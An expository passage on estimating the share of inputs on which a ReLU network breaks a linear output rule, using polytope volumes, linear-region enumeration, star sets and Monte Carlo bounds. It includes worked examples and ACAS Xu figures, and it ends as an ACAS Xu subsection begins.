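# Computing the volume of polytopes and of unions of linear regions, and measuring how often a ReLU network breaks a rule

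## The share of inputs on which a ReLU network breaks a rule

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers use networks to label images, control vehicles and, in the ACAS Xu system, help aircraft avoid collisions. The people who deploy a network often want its output to satisfy a rule, for instance that a certain score must stay below a limit. Training on examples does not guarantee that the output satisfies the rule for every input. The *violating share* is the fraction of a chosen input domain's volume on which the network breaks the rule.

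A ReLU network divides its domain into finitely many flat-sided bodies called polytopes, and on each one it computes an affine function (linear plus a constant). If the rule is linear too, the inputs that break it form a finite union of polytopes, so finding their share comes down to computing a volume. Geometers and computer scientists studied that problem long before it came up for neural networks.

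### Whether, and how much

Most work on verifying neural networks concerns a yes/no question, which *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines as whether the network maps every point in a set X of inputs into a set Y of acceptable outputs. In practice, verifiers search for a counterexample, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. A verifier returns "SAT" (satisfiable) with an input that breaks the rule, or "UNSAT" if no such input exists, which proves the rule.

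A verifier returns UNSAT if no input breaks the rule and SAT if at least one does, so a SAT result doesn't show how often the network breaks it. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and should never output a negative number. The input (1, 0) produces −5, so the result is SAT, but it would also be SAT if (1, 0) were the only violation. Marzari and colleagues therefore count the violations among inputs rounded to two decimals, and find that the network breaks the rule on 8,951 of the 10,201 possible points, or 87.7%. They call this ratio the violation rate and propose using it to rank networks that have all failed the yes/no test and to guide training towards fewer violations.

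On a finite grid, the inputs that break a rule can be counted. Over continuous inputs, any violating set with positive volume contains infinitely many points, so *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the portion of the input space that breaks the rule. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) say that a network satisfies a quantitative property if the inputs with acceptable outputs fill at least a proportion p of the input set's volume. In their example, a network assigns a car to one of four parking lots and must choose the first lot on at least 90% of that lot's area.

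One can also weight the inputs by how likely they are. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from a probability distribution over inputs and compute a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. The violating share is the special case in which equal volumes of the domain are equally likely. Whether that weighting suits a given application has to be judged separately.

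### Polytopes and volume

A *half-space* is the set of points on or to one side of a flat boundary, meaning the points x with a·x ≤ b for some fixed vector a and number b. A *polyhedron* is an intersection of finitely many half-spaces. A *polytope* is a bounded polyhedron, though Liu and colleagues do not require boundedness. In the plane, a polytope with positive area is a convex polygon.

A polytope has two standard descriptions. The *H-representation* is a list of m inequalities in n variables, usually written Ax ≤ b. The *V-representation* is a list of the polytope's vertices, or corners, and the polytope is the smallest convex set that contains them. One list can be much longer than the other. A cube in n dimensions needs 2n inequalities but has 2ⁿ vertices, so for n = 20 it has 40 inequalities and 1,048,576 vertices. ReLU networks naturally lead to inequalities, many of which may be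 redundant, meaning that the others imply them.

*Volume* means length in one dimension, area in two, and the usual extension of these in higher dimensions. A set that lies inside a hyperplane (a line in the plane, a plane in space) has zero volume. If several pieces overlap only in sets of zero volume, the volume of their union is the sum of their volumes.

### ReLU networks and linear regions

Each hidden layer of a ReLU network applies an affine map to its input and then replaces every negative result with zero. This replacement is the *rectified linear unit*, ReLU(s) = max(0, s). The final layer applies only an affine map. Each coordinate of a hidden layer is a *neuron*, and the number that enters its ReLU is the neuron's *preactivation*.

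A neuron is *on* at an input if its preactivation is positive, and *off* otherwise. The *activation pattern* at that input is the on/off state of every hidden neuron. Here, a *linear region* is the set of inputs in the domain that share one activation pattern, together with the boundary of that set.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) lists six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region from the literature. Some, like the one above, depend on the on/off states. Others depend only on the function that the network computes, and merge neighbouring regions where the formula is the same. One small network in the paper has seven regions if every activation pattern counts, five if regions without area are excluded, and three if connected pieces with the same formula are merged. The choice of definition can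 therefore change the number of regions, but it doesn't affect their total volume, because pieces without volume add nothing and cutting a piece in two leaves the total unchanged.

### Why the violating set is a union of polytopes

Let f be a network with N hidden neurons, and let the domain D be a polytope (usually a box). Suppose the network breaks the rule when its output y satisfies a list of linear inequalities, Ay ≤ b. The violating set is then the *preimage* of {y : Ay ≤ b} in D, meaning all the inputs in D that f maps into that set.

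On all inputs with the same activation pattern, a ReLU network computes a single affine function, f(x) = Cx + d. The preactivations in the first hidden layer are affine functions of the input x. A neuron that is on outputs its preactivation unchanged, and a neuron that is off outputs zero, so the first layer's outputs are also affine in x. Each later layer applies an affine map to the previous layer's outputs, so the same argument applies up to the network's output. The matrix C and the vector d come from multiplying out the network's weights and biases, with the rows of the off neurons set to zero.

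An input has this pattern exactly when every preactivation has the right sign, which gives one linear inequality per hidden neuron, the same count as in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019). "On" means strictly positive, and a strict inequality leaves out part of the boundary. However, Vincent and Schwager (2022) note in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* that a neuron whose preactivation is exactly zero outputs zero whether it counts as on or off, so one can replace > with ≥ without changing the function. The linear region is therefore a polyhedron intersected with D, and so a polytope.

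On this region the network breaks the rule when A(Cx + d) ≤ b, which rearranges to

ACx ≤ b − Ad.

These are again linear inequalities in x. Adding them to the inequalities of the region gives another polytope, possibly an empty one. Every input has some pattern and there are at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the violating set is a union of finitely many polytopes. (How many patterns really occur is another matter, and usually what limits exact methods.)

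It remains to see how the pieces overlap. Take two different patterns that both occur, find the first layer in which they differ, and pick a neuron there that is on in one pattern and off in the other. All earlier layers agree, so this neuron's preactivation is the same affine function g(x) in both cases. One region lies where g ≥ 0 and the other where g ≤ 0, so they can meet only where g = 0. Since g is positive at some inputs and not at others, it is not constant, and g = 0 describes a hyperplane. The overlap has zero volume. With Q₁, …, Q_M for the violating polytopes,

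violating share = (vol Q₁ + … + vol Q_M) / vol D.

The argument assumes that the outputs that break the rule form a single polyhedron, but for classifiers they often form a union of several. If the correct label must score higher than every other label, the network breaks the rule whenever another label scores at least as high, so the outputs that break the rule form a union of half-spaces, one for each other label. Treating the half-spaces one at a time still produces a finite union of polytopes in the input space, but an input on which two labels outscore the correct one belongs to more than one polytope. These overlaps can have positive volume, and adding up the volumes of the polytopes would count them more than once.

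Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, trace this result to earlier work by Maire. They suspect that it is not better known because Maire was studying piecewise-affine approximations of sigmoid functions, which were popular at the time. In one of their own experiments, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to approximate the parabola x²/20 for inputs between −20 and 20, then computed every input that the network maps to an output between 100 and 105. This preimage is the union of two intervals, [−80.88, −77.35] and [68.46, 71.48]. For the parabola itself, the intervals would start at about 44.72 on either side of zero, so the network extrapolates badly. The example shows that the pieces of a preimage can lie far from each other and from the training data.

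*Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) runs the construction forwards, pushing a union of polyhedra through the network layer by layer to get a union of polyhedra in the output space. The network is safe if and only if this output set doesn't intersect the unsafe region. This determines exactly whether any input in the original set breaks the rule, but not what share of inputs do. A ReLU can map a large set of inputs to a single output, so we can't tell from the size of the output set how many inputs produced it.

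### A network small enough to solve by hand

Let the domain be the unit square, with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and let the network have two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂.

The network breaks the rule when y ≥ 1/2. The neuron h₁ is active above the falling diagonal of the square, and h₂ is active below the rising one. The two diagonals cut the square into four triangles, each of area 1/4, one for each activation pattern.

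| h₁ | h₂ | Part of the square | Output y | Where y ≥ 1/2 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | left triangle | 0 | nowhere | 0 |
| off | on | bottom triangle | x₂ − x₁ | nowhere | 0 |
| on | off | top triangle | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | triangle (1/2, 1), (3/4, 3/4), (1, 1) | 1/16 |
| on | on | right triangle | 2x₂ − 1 | triangle (3/4, 3/4), (1, 3/4), (1, 1) | 1/32 |

Both neurons are off on a quarter of the square, and the output there is zero. Where only h₂ is on, the output is never positive. No input in either region breaks the rule.

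When only h₁ is on, y ≥ 1/2 means x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3/2. Seven inequalities define this piece: four for the square, two for the neurons and one for the rule. Four are redundant, and the other three, x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3/2, bound a triangle with a base of 1/2 along the top edge of the square, a height of 1/4 and an area of 1/16. When both neurons are on, x₁ cancels from the output and the condition becomes x₂ ≥ 3/4, which leaves a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1/4 and an area of 1/32.

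The triangles share only the segment from (3/4, 3/4) to (1, 1), which has no area. The square has area 1, so the violating share is 1/16 + 1/32 = 3/32, or 9.375%. Together the triangles form a trapezoid with corners (1/2, 1), (3/4, 3/4), (1, 3/4) and (1, 1), and the trapezoid formula also gives 3/32. The union is convex in this example, but in general it may be non-convex or even disconnected.

A verifier would answer SAT both for this network, where about 9% of inputs break the rule, and for the one that Marzari and colleagues used, where about 88% do. It can also answer SAT when the violating share is zero. If we raise the threshold for this network from 1/2 to 1, the only violating input left in the square is the corner (1, 1), which is enough for SAT but has no area.

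Replacing the square with a grid changes the share slightly. With the original threshold and steps of 0.01, 1,001 of the 10,201 grid points violate the rule, or 9.81%. The excess comes from points on the edges of the trapezoid, each of which counts in full. With steps of 0.001, the share falls to 9.42%.

### Estimates, oracles and counting problems

For larger networks, an exact sum is often infeasible to compute, and a randomized algorithm may return an estimate instead. An *(ε, δ)-estimate* of a quantity V is a random number that lies between (1 − ε)V and (1 + ε)V with probability at least 1 − δ. For the share 3/32, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm must return a number between about 0.084 and 0.103 with probability at least 0.95. The permitted error is proportional to the share.

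A *membership oracle* for a body is a subroutine that takes a point and returns only whether the point lies in the body. For a polytope in H-representation, it can check the m inequalities. For the violating set of a network, it can run the network once. In the example above, (0.9, 0.9) gives y = 0.8, which is a violation, and (0.9, 0.7) gives y = 0.4, which is not. The oracle does not indicate how near the point is to the boundary, but many volume algorithms need little more than its yes-or-no answer.

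*#P* (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, where a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A standard example is counting the ways to make a logical formula true. A problem is *#P-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in #P, and *#P-complete* if it is also in #P. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting a network's violating inputs on a grid is #P-complete by matching the violating inputs of a suitable network one to one with the solutions of a logical formula. Computing the exact volume of a single polytope from its inequalities is also #P-hard.

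## Deciding what kind of answer is needed, and when plain sampling is enough

The choice of method depends on the kind of answer the task requires. Exact volumes are hard to compute, but many questions about a network don't require them. An engineer choosing between a network that breaks a rule on 9% of its inputs and one that breaks it on 88% can tolerate an error of several percentage points. Showing that a network breaks the rule on less than one input in a million requires a much smaller error.

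### Three kinds of answer

An *additive-error estimate* of the violating share p is a random number that lies within a fixed distance ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01, it can distinguish a share of 9% from one of 88%, but it is almost useless for a share near 10⁻⁶, because a program that always prints 0 would also meet the requirement.

A *relative-error estimate* is the (ε, δ)-estimate defined earlier, which allows an error of εp instead of ε. Because p is at most 1, it also meets the additive requirement with the same ε and δ, so *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) calls the relative guarantee the stronger one. A relative-error estimate suits tasks where the order of magnitude matters, such as telling 10⁻⁶ from 10⁻⁵.

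A *certified bound* is an upper or lower bound on p that a method proves with certainty. For example, Li and colleagues proved that one ACAS Xu network with normally distributed inputs has between about a 2.8% and 7.7% probability of an unsafe output. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) call an algorithm *sound* if its proofs are always valid, and *probably sound* if they are valid only with some probability fixed in advance. They prefer sound algorithms for high-risk applications.

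### Plain Monte Carlo

The simplest way to get an additive-error estimate is to try random inputs. A program draws N points independently and uniformly from the domain, runs the network on each, counts the X points that break the rule, and returns p̂ = X/N. If the domain is a box, the program can draw each coordinate separately from its own interval. A general polytope may require a random walk inside it. The method needs only a membership oracle for the violating set, so it works without the network's weights or a list of linear regions.

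Each point breaks the rule with probability p. The estimate p̂ therefore equals p on average, and its standard error, the typical size of its deviation from p, is √(p(1 − p)/N). In the two-input example above, p = 3/32, so 10,000 samples give a standard error of

√(0.09375 × 0.90625 / 10,000) ≈ 0.003.

About two-thirds of such runs would return a number between 0.091 and 0.097.

That formula contains p, which the user doesn't know. Hoeffding's inequality, which *MCPA* (2019) applies to testing programs, avoids the problem with a bound that holds for every p:

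P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of ±0.01 at 95% confidence, ln 40 ≈ 3.689, and dividing by 0.0002 gives about 18,400 samples.

The formula does not include the number of inputs n, because each sampled point gives a yes or a no however many coordinates it has, and the distribution of X depends only on N and p. Adding inputs can make each run of the network slower and can change p, but 18,400 random samples are still enough for ±0.01. A grid with steps of 0.01, by contrast, grows from 10,201 points with two inputs to about 10.5 billion with five.

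Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra samples than raising the precision. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises N only from 18,400 to about 72,500, because N depends on δ through a logarithm, but dividing ε by ten multiplies N by a hundred. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) consider an error of ±0.0005 at 99% confidence. Their version of the bound requires over 55 million samples, which would take more than 1,083 hours of GPU time at 70.9 milliseconds per run of a large image classifier. Part of this is due to a loose constant. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 10.6 million samples for the same guarantee, which would still take over 200 hours.

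Small networks run much faster. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), Marzari, Corsi and colleagues tested an ACAS Xu network on a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds and found that 99.25% were safe. The violating share is therefore about 0.75%, with a standard error of less than 0.01 percentage points. When the network and the violating share are about this size, there seems to be little reason to use anything other than plain sampling if only the number is needed.

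### Small shares and relative error

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, p = 1/2, where the results vary most, so its margin is wider than necessary when p is near 0 or 1. With 10,000 samples, it gives a 95% margin of ±0.0136 for the two-input example, while the margin based on the standard error is about ±0.0057. In one test in *Understanding Understanding* (2024), Hoeffding's inequality gave a sample size on the order of ten million, while a Chernoff bound, which takes the size of p into account, gave fewer than 10,000.

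Relative error reverses the picture, because small shares become the expensive ones. Dividing the standard error by p gives √((1 − p)/(pN)). If we want this to equal ε, we need

N = (1 − p)/(pε²) ≈ 1/(pε²) for small p.

With p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁸ samples, of which about 100 break the rule. A hundred violations are enough for a 10% standard error at any small p, and nearly all the computation goes to samples that don't break the rule.

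The table combines this formula with the two speeds above. The times are extrapolations, and running many inputs in parallel would shorten the times in the last column.

| Violating share | Samples for a 10% standard error | Time at 1 million runs per 0.6 s | Time at 70.9 ms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/32 | 967 | under 1 ms | 69 seconds |
| 10⁻³ | 99,900 | 0.06 seconds | 2 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 1 minute | 82 days |
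| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 17 hours | 225 years |

Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% with 95% probability takes nearly four times as many samples as reaching a standard error of 10%, by the usual normal approximation. A Chernoff bound, which requires no approximation, shows that N ≥ 3 ln(2/δ)/(pε²) samples are enough for ε up to 1. For the same guarantee, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives about 11,800 samples for the share 3/32 and 1.1 billion for 10⁻⁶.

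Since p is unknown, the user can't calculate N in advance from these formulas, but a program can decide while sampling when to stop. For networks with random weights, *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) describes a program that checks after every sample whether the estimate meets the requested additive error and confidence. It switches between two bounds, one tighter when the estimate is near 0 or 1 and the other tighter when it is near 1/2.

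Better statistics can't remove the factor 1/p from the sample count. Estimating an unknown mean μ to within relative error ε takes at least on the order of 1/(με²) samples in general, a lower bound that grows out of work by Canetti, Even and Goldreich and that Bringmann, Larsen and colleagues (2024) recall in *Approximating Klee's Measure Problem and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation*. The violating share p is the mean of a variable that equals 1 on violations and 0 elsewhere, so a faster method has to use more than a yes or no at each random point. Rare-event sampling uses a score to move towards the violating set in stages. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such method needs roughly 10⁵ runs for a probability of 10⁻⁵, against 10⁷ for plain sampling at 10% relative error.

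### Testing a threshold instead

Sometimes the user only needs to know whether p is below some limit θ. Baluta and colleagues wrote PROVERO to check this, and it can stop early when p is far from θ. The user also chooses a tolerance η. If p ≤ θ, the tool returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ, and if p > θ + η, it returns "no" with at least that probability. If p lies between θ and θ + η, either result is acceptable.

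PROVERO picks two values θ₁ < θ₂ on the same side of the limit and draws enough samples to distinguish p ≤ θ₁ from p > θ₂. It starts with a wide gap between the values, because the number of samples needed shrinks as the square of the gap grows. If both values lie below the limit and the test finds p ≤ θ₁, the answer is "yes". The corresponding test above the limit can give "no". If neither test gives an answer, PROVERO halves the gaps and repeats the tests. It divides δ among all the tests it might run, which keeps the total chance of a wrong answer below δ.

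For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true share p = 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples, compared with 55 million for direct estimation. This advantage disappears as p approaches θ.

### When no sample breaks the rule

If N samples contain no violations, the estimated share is 0. Putting p = 0 into the standard error formula also gives 0, even though the true share is still uncertain. It is better to work out which shares could plausibly have produced no violations in N samples.

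If the true share is p, all N samples miss the violating set with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. At 95% confidence we can reject every p for which this probability is below 0.05. The largest share that survives is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because ln 20 ≈ 3. Ten thousand samples without a violation therefore give an upper 95% bound of about 0.0003, and a million give 0.000003.

Marzari and colleagues use the same calculation in ε-ProVe, a program that finds safe parts of a domain. It splits the domain into boxes, draws 3,500 points in each, and labels a box safe if none of its points breaks the rule. They want 99.9% confidence that violations fill at most 0.5% of every box labeled safe. For a single box, 1,379 points would be enough. With up to 10,000 boxes, it is more likely that at least one will pass by luck, so they need about 3,250 points per box.

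However large N is, 3/N stays above zero, so a clean sample never proves that a network is safe. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 rules for this network could fail. The paper tested each rule on 10¹⁰ random inputs, which took about three minutes per rule, and found no violation for 8 of the 172. For those eight rules, the 95% bound on the share of inputs that break the rule is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. That bound may be accurate, but counterexamples still exist, and someone searching for them deliberately might find one.

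A formal verifier can settle whether any violations exist. After a million samples produced no violation on a second ACAS Xu network, Marzari and colleagues used a verifier to confirm that the network had none.

### When polytopes are worth their cost

The first case is a tiny violating share. If we raise the threshold in the two-input example from 1/2 to 1 − t, where t is at most 1/2, the two violating triangles shrink towards the corner (1, 1). Their areas become t²/4 and t²/8, so the violating share is 3t²/8, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ at a threshold of 0.998. The exact calculation is no harder than before, but plain sampling would need about 67 million runs for a 10% standard error, and 10,000 runs would include no violations 98.5% of the time. In larger networks too, once a program has found a violating polytope, the work of computing its volume depends far more on its dimension and inequalities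 than on its size. Finding all the polytopes may still take too much computation.

Certified bounds also require some reasoning about whole regions, since a finite set of points can't rule out violations between them. This is slow even on ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs. Li and colleagues needed between 47 and 386 seconds with parallel computing to certify ranges 0.015 to 0.076 wide, and a basic branch-and-bound method ran out of time after two hours. Random sampling gives a range 0.02 wide after 18,400 runs. The small chance of an unlucky sample seems a weak reason to use a certified method instead, since extra samples reduce that chance with little computation. A stronger reason is that a certified method can show that part of the domain contains no violations, however small.

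Finally, the user may want the violating regions, for instance to retrain the network on them. Sampling finds individual violating points but doesn't show how far the regions around them extend. Marzari and colleagues report that exact enumeration took 234 and 196 minutes on two networks with only two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The approximate method ε-ProVe took less than half a second on each and found nearly all of the safe area (78.5% of the domain for the first network, compared with the exact figure of 79.1%), but a box it labels safe may still contain a few violations.

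## Splitting a network into linear regions and summing their violating volumes

Instead of sampling, one can compute the violating volume exactly by finding every violating polytope Q₁, …, Q_M and adding up their volumes. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and so 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns, too many to check one by one. Practical programs therefore build the patterns neuron by neuron and drop a partial pattern as soon as no input in the domain can produce it.

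### The procedure

The program keeps a list of pieces, each consisting of a polytope of inputs and the affine function that the layers processed so far compute on that polytope.

1. Start with a single piece, the whole domain D, with the function f(x) = x.
2. Apply the next layer's weights and biases to the function of every piece. The polytopes stay the same.
3. Take the neurons of that layer one at a time and find the smallest and largest preactivation on the piece. If the smallest is at least zero, the neuron is on and nothing changes. If the largest is at most zero, the neuron is off and its output becomes zero.
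4. If the preactivation can be both positive and negative, the neuron is *unstable* on this piece. Cut the polytope in two along the hyperplane where the preactivation is zero. The neuron keeps its value on the positive half and outputs zero on the negative half.
5. Discard empty pieces and return to step 2 for the next hidden layer.
6. Apply the output layer. Add the inequalities that describe a violation to each piece, rewritten in terms of the inputs, and discard the pieces that are now empty.
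7. Compute the volume of each remaining polytope, add the volumes and divide by vol D.

Steps 3, 5 and 6 rely on linear programming, which minimises or maximises a linear function over a polytope, or finds that the polytope is empty, in polynomial time. Finding a neuron's range takes two linear programs, so following one piece through an ACAS Xu network can take 600. The toolbox described in *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) solves fewer because it first estimates each range quickly from the ranges of the individual variables.

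If the program recomputes a neuron's range after every cut, both halves of each cut have positive volume and step 5 discards nothing. Finding the ranges once per layer takes less computation, but a cut for one neuron may leave a later neuron with only one sign on a piece, and cutting that piece for the later neuron produces an empty half.

The sum in step 7 is correct if the violating outputs form a single polyhedron. Otherwise the polytopes can overlap, and computing their total volume requires the methods for unions described later. Computing the volume of each polytope is a separate problem. Since the volumes are added, the program can measure each polytope right after step 6 and then delete it.

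Xiang and colleagues described a layer's output as a union over all 2ʷ sign combinations of its w neurons. For a layer of 50 neurons, that is about 10¹⁵ combinations per piece. Splitting each piece one neuron at a time gives the same union but skips every combination whose first few signs are already impossible.

### Star sets

The procedure maps and cuts pieces over and over, so both operations need to be cheap. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, represent each piece as a *star set*, a triple ⟨c, V, P⟩. The *centre* c is a vector with one entry per neuron of the current layer, the *basis* V is a matrix, and the *predicate* P is a polytope {α : Cα ≤ d}. The star represents the set

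{c + Vα : α ∈ P},

which is an affine image of P. For the domain D, we can take c = 0, the identity matrix for V, and P = D. The predicate variables α₁, …, αₙ are then the inputs themselves.

Applying a layer with weights W and biases b gives

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.

Only the centre and the basis change. Updating them between two ACAS Xu layers of 50 neurons, with five predicate variables, takes 15,000 multiplications, regardless of how many inequalities P has.

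To cut the star with a half-space h·z ≤ g, where z stands for the layer's values, substitute z = c + Vα. The result is

(hV)α ≤ g − h·c,

a single new inequality for P. The centre and basis stay as they were. Turning a neuron off means setting its entry of c and its row of V to zero. A star is empty exactly when its predicate is empty, which one linear program can check.

*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) shows that the same operations cover other piecewise linear activations. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative preactivations by a small constant γ instead of replacing them with zero, so the program multiplies the row by γ.

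A program that stores inequalities on z directly has to do more work, because it must compute new inequalities for the image after every layer. In the NNV paper, Tran and colleagues attribute the slowness of this approach to the affine maps and to repeated conversion between the H- and V-representations.

Each cut adds at most one inequality to the predicate, so an ACAS Xu piece has at most 10 inequalities for the input box, 300 for the neurons and a few for the rule, all in five variables.

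In the two-input network from the first example, the hidden layer computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ − x₂. The centre of the domain star changes from (0, 0) to (−1, 0), the rows of the basis become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the predicate is still the unit square. Both preactivations range from −1 to 1, so both neurons are unstable, and cutting along α₁ + α₂ = 1 and α₁ = α₂ gives four stars. In the star where both neurons are on, the output layer y = h₁ − h₂ changes the centre to −1 and the basis to the single row (0, 2), so y = 2α₂ − 1. The violation y ≥ 1/2 then becomes α₂ ≥ 3/4, which is the input inequality x₂ ≥ 3/4 because α₂ is the input x₂.

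### Vertices instead of inequalities

*Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) carries a polytope's vertices through the network. An affine map then requires only a matrix multiplication for each vertex. The ReLU takes more work, because the program has to find the polytope's edges and cut those along which a preactivation changes sign. In the paper's small example, an edge runs from (−0.988, 1.453) to (1.596, 0.102), and the first coordinate reaches zero 38.2% of the way along, at (0, 0.936).

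To find the edges, the program tests every pair of vertices by solving a small optimisation problem. With five inputs, the box has 32 vertices and 496 pairs. With 20 inputs, it has over a million vertices and about 5.5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so the approach suits networks with few inputs. Zago and colleagues report that their exact version beat earlier published results on ACAS Xu, especially those of other reachability methods.

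The mapped vertices describe the output set, but measuring violations would also require the original input coordinates of every vertex. The program could keep these with little extra work, since each new crossing point lies the same fraction of the way along the edge in input space as along the mapped edge.

### Measuring the inputs, not the outputs

Measuring the volume of the output polytopes that break the rule gives the wrong answer, because each affine map can stretch, shrink or flatten a piece.

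In the two-input example, each of the four on/off cases covers a triangle of inputs with area 1/4. Where both neurons are on, the basis has determinant −2, so the triangle's image in the hidden layer has area 1/2. Where only one neuron is on, the other neuron's coordinate is zero, so the image is a line segment with no area. Where both are off, the image is a single point.

The problem is worse at the output layer. The two violating triangles have areas 1/16 and 1/32, but the network maps both onto the same interval, from 1/2 to 1, so the violating share of 3/32 cannot be calculated from that interval alone.

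With an exact star-based method, the solution is to measure the predicates. Every cut removes part of the original predicate P and no step changes the meaning of the predicate variables, so each final predicate is a subset of P. Tran and colleagues prove in the 2019 paper that the complete set of violating inputs is the union of the stars formed by the *domain's* centre and basis with the final violating predicates P̄₁, …, P̄_M. The violating share is therefore

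(vol P̄₁ + … + vol P̄_M) / vol P.

The domain's basis can be any invertible square matrix, not only the identity. The basis multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so rescaling the inputs doesn't change the share. But if the domain's star has more predicate variables than dimensions, several values of α can describe one input, and the ratio no longer measures the share of inputs.

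The formula fails for approximate star methods for another reason. To avoid splitting the set at an unstable neuron with preactivation s between l and u, they add a new variable β for its output and require β ≥ 0, β ≥ s and β ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l). These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. The method then needs only one star per layer, but the predicate gains a dimension for each such neuron, so its volume is no longer a volume of inputs. Such a set can still help to bound the violating share.

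In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), the same group replaced the centre and the basis vectors with whole images and called the result an *ImageStar*. If only 20 pixel values of a picture may vary, the set of possible pictures has zero volume in the space of all pixels. The ImageStar's predicate has positive volume in 20 dimensions, so the violating share is still defined, but only relative to those 20 pixel values.

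### How many pieces there can be

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron contributes at most one hyperplane to the input space. The number of linear regions is then at most R(w, n), the largest number of parts into which w hyperplanes can cut n-dimensional space. Suppose w − 1 hyperplanes are in place and we add another. The new hyperplane has n − 1 dimensions, so the old ones cut it into at most R(w − 1, n − 1) parts, and each part splits one existing region in two. Hence

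R(w, n) ≤ R(w − 1, n) + R(w − 1, n − 1).

Binomial coefficients follow the same pattern, which leads to the bound

R(w, n) ≤ C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, n),

where C(w, j) is the number of ways to choose j of w objects. The two-input example has w = 2 and n = 2, and 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 matches its four triangles. With 50 neurons and five inputs, the bound is 2,369,936, compared with 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ patterns.

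The bound is far below 2ʷ only when the number of inputs n is small compared with w. For fixed n, it grows roughly like wⁿ/n!, which is polynomial in w. Once n reaches w, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ʷ, so the bound no longer excludes any activation patterns.

Within one region of the first layer, the second layer's preactivations are affine in the input, so w more hyperplanes can cut that region. Repeating this for L layers gives at most R(w, n)ᴸ regions, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸ for the six hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) tightens this kind of bound. If only three neurons of a layer are on, the region enters the next layer with at most three dimensions, so hyperplanes can cut it into fewer parts.

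Depth really can multiply the regions. The function

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half, so it folds the interval in two. Ten such layers in a row use 20 neurons and produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear pieces, while 20 neurons in a single hidden layer produce at most 21. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), use folds of this kind in every input direction. Their lower bound implies that some network with the shape of an ACAS Xu network has at least 2.4 × 10³¹ regions.

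Those weights are chosen specially, and ordinary networks seem to have far fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick, in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), prove that a randomly initialised network with N neurons has on average at most about Nⁿ activation patterns, whatever its depth, and their experiments suggest that training doesn't change this much. For N = 300 and n = 5, Nⁿ is about 2.4 × 10¹². The bound holds only on average and leaves out a constant factor, so it can't guarantee that a particular network has few enough patterns to enumerate.

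### Counts and times on ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu system contains 45 networks, each with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. The outputs are scores for five instructions to the pilot. One standard rule, property 3, requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score for any input in a certain box. A network breaks this rule when that score is no higher than any of the other four, so the violating outputs form a single polyhedron and there are no overlaps.

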